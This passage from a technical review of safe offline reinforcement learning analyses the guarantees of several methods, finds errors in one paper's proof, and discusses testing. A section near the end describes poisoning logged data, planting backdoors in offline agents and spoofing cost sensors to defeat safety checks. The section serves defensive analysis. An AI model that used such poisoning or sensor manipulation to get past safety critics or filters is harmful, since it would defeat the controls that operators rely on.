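SAS needs high density to go with low cost. To connect the two, Han and colleagues define a feasible region as the state-action pairs with

$$\hat\rho^{\pi}(s,a) \ \ge\ \frac{d}{C_{\max}\,D_{\text{conc}}},$$

where $d$ is the budget, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a single step and $D_{\text{conc}}$ is the optimal policy's concentrability coefficient. This condition asks for high occupancy and ignores what the pair costs. At the fork, with a budget of 0.20 and a maximum cost of 1, the threshold is at most 0.20. An agent that copies the logs takes the short route 60 percent of the time, so the short route qualifies, even though always taking it raises the expected cost from 0.30 to 0.50.

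The threshold also moves in the wrong direction, because a smaller budget $d$ lowers it and allows more pairs when it should allow fewer. With a budget of zero, every pair is feasible. Poor coverage also allows more pairs, because a large $D_{\text{conc}}$ lowers the threshold.

The appendix gives a different argument, in which no high-cost pair has an occupancy above $d/C_{\max}$. This is closer to what safety requires, but it treats the total cost as an average over pairs when it is a sum. For example, a robot might have one safe route, which it takes 20 percent of the time, and five hazardous routes with a cost of 1, which it takes 16 percent of the time each. With a budget of 0.20, every route satisfies the appendix's conditions, but the robot's expected cost is 0.80, four times the budget.

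The definition of concentrability does give a valid link between coverage and cost. Since $d^\pi(s,a) \le C^\pi \mu(s,a)$ for every pair, multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,c(s,a)\ \le\ C^{\pi}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

A policy's average cost is at most its coefficient times the average cost of the logs. For the policy that always takes the short route, this bound is $1.67 \times 0.30 = 0.50$, which equals the true cost. For the policy that always takes the long route, the bound is 0.75, although the true cost is zero. The bound is loose for careful policies, but the only cost data it needs is the logs' average, so individual steps don't need cost labels.

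Han and colleagues reply that DSRL's expert runs concentrate in safe regions. The bound also shows when this is enough to guarantee that a policy stays within budget. If the logged runs averaged 40 percent of the budget, any policy with a coefficient of up to 2.5 would stay within it, prompted or not. But on the 12 main SAS tasks, an agent that cloned all the logs averaged 1.06 times the budget. If the logs averaged about the same, the bound can't guarantee this for any policy, because no coefficient is below 1. Even without a guarantee, the concentration of expert runs in safe regions may explain SAS's results on these tasks.

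The same inequality could turn a Lyapunov density model into a cost guarantee. If there are finitely many state-action pairs and a policy visits only those with a logged density of at least $c$, its coefficient is at most $1/c$. With a threshold of $c = 0.1$, the bound would guarantee that the policy stays within budget only if the average cost in the logs were at most a tenth of the budget. In a task with a million equally common pairs, $c$ could be at most one in a million, which would make the bound too loose to be useful.

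### What SAS's Theorem 4 proves

Han and colleagues also give a probabilistic guarantee, which they present as evidence that SAS is "not merely a heuristic". Theorem 4 concerns $\tau_{\text{best}}$, the run that the algorithm selects, and bounds its chance of leaving the safe set $\mathcal{R}$:

$$P\big[\tau_{\text{best}} \not\subset \mathcal{R}\big] \ \le\ (\bar E/c_2)^{NT} + e^{-2Mu^2/T}, \qquad u = \frac{\kappa\,(c_2-c_1)}{L}.$$

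$N$ and $M$ are the numbers of imagined runs in the algorithm's two loops, and $T$ is the length of a run. $\bar E$ is the average energy of logged pairs, where high energy means a pair is unfamiliar. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lowest and highest energies allowed, $L$ is the limit on how much $G_{\text{SAS}}$ can change in one step, and $\kappa$ is a scaling constant. The bound goes to zero as $N$ and $M$ grow.

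The first term comes from Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a pair's energy reaches $c_2$ by $\bar E/c_2$. The proof raises this to the power $NT$ to bound the chance that every step of every run is unfamiliar. But a single unfamiliar step takes a run out of the set, so the proof should instead bound the chance that each of the $N$ runs contains at least one unfamiliar step, which leaves the algorithm with no good run to select.

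If each step independently has a 10 percent chance of being too unfamiliar and $\bar E/c_2$ is also 0.1, the two probabilities are very different with five imagined runs.

| Steps per run | First term of the bound | Chance that all five runs contain an unfamiliar step | Runs needed to bring this chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{-50}$ | 0.12 | 11 |
| 20 | $10^{-100}$ | 0.52 | 36 |
| 50 | $10^{-250}$ | 0.97 | 892 |
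| 100 | $10^{-500}$ | 0.9999 | about 173,000 |

The event that matters is the agent leaving the set, and longer runs make this more likely because each extra step is another chance to leave. Han and colleagues, by contrast, write that longer runs tighten the bound.

The exponent also depends on the steps being independent draws from the dataset. Steps in a real run are closely related, since a robot in an unfamiliar corner will probably still be there at the next step. If the steps in each run were either all familiar or all unfamiliar, the chance that all five runs failed would be $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, which is better than the 0.12 in the table but far worse than $10^{-50}$. If the runs also succeeded or failed together, because they all begin in the same difficult state, the chance would be 0.1 no matter how many the agent imagined. Han and colleagues say that similar bounds hold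 for dependent data up to constant factors, but a constant factor in the exponent can change the probability greatly. If ten consecutive steps carry as much information as one independent step, $10^{-50}$ becomes $10^{-5}$.

Markov's inequality also requires the energy to be nonnegative, but energy is negative wherever the density exceeds 1. This can easily happen with continuous actions or with the unnormalized occupancy measure that Han and colleagues use.

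The proof also assumes part of its conclusion. It takes $c_2$ to be larger than the lowest peak energy among the $N$ runs, so the run with the lowest peak stays below $c_2$ by assumption, and the first term has nothing left to bound. The final prompt also comes from a run in the second loop, and the algorithm selects that run by counting descents, without checking its peak energy.

The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent variables is likely to rise above its mean. If $X$ is the number of steps in a run that violate the descent condition, the inequality gives

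$$P\big[X \ge \mathbb{E}[X] + u\big] \le \exp\left(-\frac{2u^2}{T}\right).$$

The proof uses the right-hand side to bound the chance that $X$ itself is at least $u$, leaving out the mean. In a 100-step run whose energy goes up and down without a trend, about 50 steps will violate the condition. If the limit is 20 violations, all five runs are practically certain to reach it. The proof's formula instead gives a chance of 0.0003 for one run, and raising this to the fifth power for five runs gives about $4 \times 10^{-18}$.

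Even if these steps of the proof were repaired, the theorem would describe an imagined run. The robot receives five steps of that run as a prompt and then acts in the real environment. The bound doesn't account for the accuracy of the world model or whether the agent follows its prompt. If the real run had a 0.1 percent chance of departing from the imagined one at each step, it would depart at least once in 63 percent of 1,000-step episodes.

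A sound version of the first loop's guarantee would be that if each imagined run stays in the set with probability $q$, independently of the others, then all $N$ runs leave it with probability $(1-q)^N$. An operator could estimate $q$ by generating a few hundred imagined runs. This would show how likely the search is to find a familiar run, but not how safely the robot will act. The measured reductions in cost don't depend on the theorem.

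### What each method promises

The results for the other methods also concern different quantities, so a guarantee about one quantity implies little about the others. PDOCRL trains a new policy, so it is included only for comparison.

| Method | What the theory promises | Quantity | Main assumptions | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Outcomes close to the request | Expected return or cost | Near-deterministic task; logs contain matching runs | Lucky runs; rare requests; long tasks |
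| Lyapunov density model | A way to stay on familiar ground exists | Density of logged data | Exact density and deterministic dynamics | Learning errors; harmful behavior that is common in the logs |
| SAS | The selected run probably stays familiar | Energy in an imagined run | Independent steps; accurate world model | Errors in the proof; dense but costly regions |
| CAPS | Cost within budget, plus an allowance for chance | Expected total cost | Exact cost critic; a head that minimizes cost | Underestimated costs; very random outcomes |
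| Product of experts | No action that the frozen policy rules out | Set of possible actions | Finite number of actions | Harmful actions that the frozen policy allows |
| A-Lag | A larger multiplier never raises predicted cost | Predicted cost of the next action | Fixed history | Wrong predictions; delayed harm |
| Learned safety filter | The system stays in a safe set | States visited | Valid barrier; accurate dynamics; a correction always exists | An error in either network; motor limits |
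| PDOCRL | Cost near the limit and reward near the best | Expected discounted cost and reward | Coverage of an optimal policy; sufficiently expressive networks | Poor coverage; too little data |

The results for the product of experts and A-Lag require the fewest assumptions, but neither guarantees that a robot will avoid hazards. The stronger guarantees depend on learned components being accurate wherever the adjusted policy goes. Logged data can support that assumption where it is plentiful but can't confirm it elsewhere.

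The CAPS theorem comes closest to guaranteeing what an operator with a cost budget needs, but its weak point is the accuracy of its critic. An operator who must prevent every violation needs a barrier, preferably one based on known physics instead of logged data. Kang and colleagues' guarantee is more useful as support for either approach, because it keeps the agent in regions where the critic or dynamics model has training data.

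### Poisoned logs and manipulated inputs

All of these guarantees assume that the logs record what actually happened. Suppose an attacker alters five of the 100 logged runs at the fork to look like trips along the third route with a reward of 20 and a cost of 0. The third route's concentrability coefficient falls from infinity to 20. A cost critic trained on these logs would predict no harm there. If one of CAPS's heads proposed the third route, CAPS would then send the robot down it under any budget, and in environment B the robot would hit the hazard every time.

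Disguising the short route takes more work, because the attacker would have to hide 18 of the 30 hazard hits to bring the route's average logged cost down from 0.50 to 0.20. Thinly covered parts of a dataset are therefore easier to poison, and pessimism helps only if the attacker adds too few runs to overcome the margin.

Researchers have developed data-poisoning attacks against offline agents. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) alters the logged rewards without needing to know the learner's algorithm. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the total change to the data instead of the change to each sample, so an attacker can concentrate changes where they do the most damage. That paper also cites certified defenses, such as COPA. However, a defense that works during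 training can't be applied to a policy that is already frozen.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the agent behaves normally until a trigger, such as an unusual sensor reading, appears in its input. The attacker plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data. *CS-GBA* (2026) reports successful attacks on offline agents after poisoning as little as 5 percent of the data. The attack picks samples where a value network's predictions are furthest from their training targets, and aims to get past the checks that conservative algorithms use against unfamiliar data. *PNAct* (2025) shows that backdoors also work on agents trained with safety costs.

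If a policy has a backdoor, freezing its weights leaves the backdoor in place. A separate filter or critic could still block the harmful action it triggers, but only if the filter or critic was trained on clean data. Training the policy and its filter on the same logs is convenient, but an attacker who poisons those logs could compromise both.

Test-time methods also add inputs that someone could manipulate. CDT reads a cost budget, A-Lag reads a history, and CAPS keeps a running total of cost. If a broken or hacked sensor always reports zero cost, CDT's remaining budget never falls, CAPS never becomes more cautious, and A-Lag's multiplier stays at zero. An attacker could also edit the budget directly. *PNAct* notes earlier findings that adversarial attacks can cause very high violation costs in safe reinforcement learning, so approval of a frozen policy should also cover who can write to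 these inputs.

### Testing as a separate source of assurance

An operator can also run the complete system and count violations. This supplies the new observations that the impossibility argument leaves out, and it doesn't require the logs to cover anything or any theorem to be correct. If a system has no violations in $n$ independent runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its violation rate is

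$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes 300 runs without a violation, the upper limit on its violation rate is about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a system that violated its rules in 1 percent of runs would pass 300 in a row only 4.9 percent of the time. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

| Independent runs without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
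|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Test runs in the real environment can cause the harm that offline learning is often chosen to avoid. If the true violation rate is 5 percent, 300 runs will cause about 15 violations. Running the tests in a simulator avoids that harm, but any limit they establish on the violation rate then applies only to the simulator.

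The runs have to be independent, and the system must not change between them. The 1,000 steps of one episode therefore don't count as 1,000 tests. A-Lag carries experience from one episode to the next, so each independent run must be a whole deployment. For SAS, the test must include generating the prompt, since a different random draw could produce a different prompt.

Choosing the best of many settings also invalidates the calculation. Suppose an operator tests 20 settings separately, 300 times each, and every setting has a true violation rate of 1 percent. The chance that at least one setting shows no violations is 63 percent. The operator should choose a setting first and then test it on fresh runs, or use a procedure that accounts for multiple tests.

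*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) takes the second approach when selecting training data. It scores the data with an ensemble of value networks and tries cutoffs in a fixed order, from strict to loose. At each cutoff, it checks the risk against a target using an exact test for samples drawn without replacement. It returns the last cutoff that passes, or reports that there is no certificate if none does. Reporting this would be useful in deployment methods too. But a certificate for the data doesn't carry over to a policy trained on it. At the fork, all 70 runs that avoided the hazard would pass any safety test, yet an agent that copies them has an expected cost of 0.21.

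Average cost takes more runs to verify than a violation rate, because a rare episode with a very high cost can raise the average a lot. If an episode's cost can be anything from 0 to 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality puts the 95 percent upper limit 71 above the measured average after 300 runs. An agent that averaged 10 in the test could therefore have a true average of up to 81. Reducing the margin to 5 would take about 60,000 runs. Assumptions about how costs vary would reduce that number, but the operator would have to justify them.

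A test result applies only to the conditions of the test. A backdoored agent can pass 300 runs that never include its trigger, and 300 clean runs on the long route do not show whether that route is safe after a flood. If the operator changes the budget, the prompt or the filter, the policy may visit different states, so the operator has to start counting clean runs again from zero.
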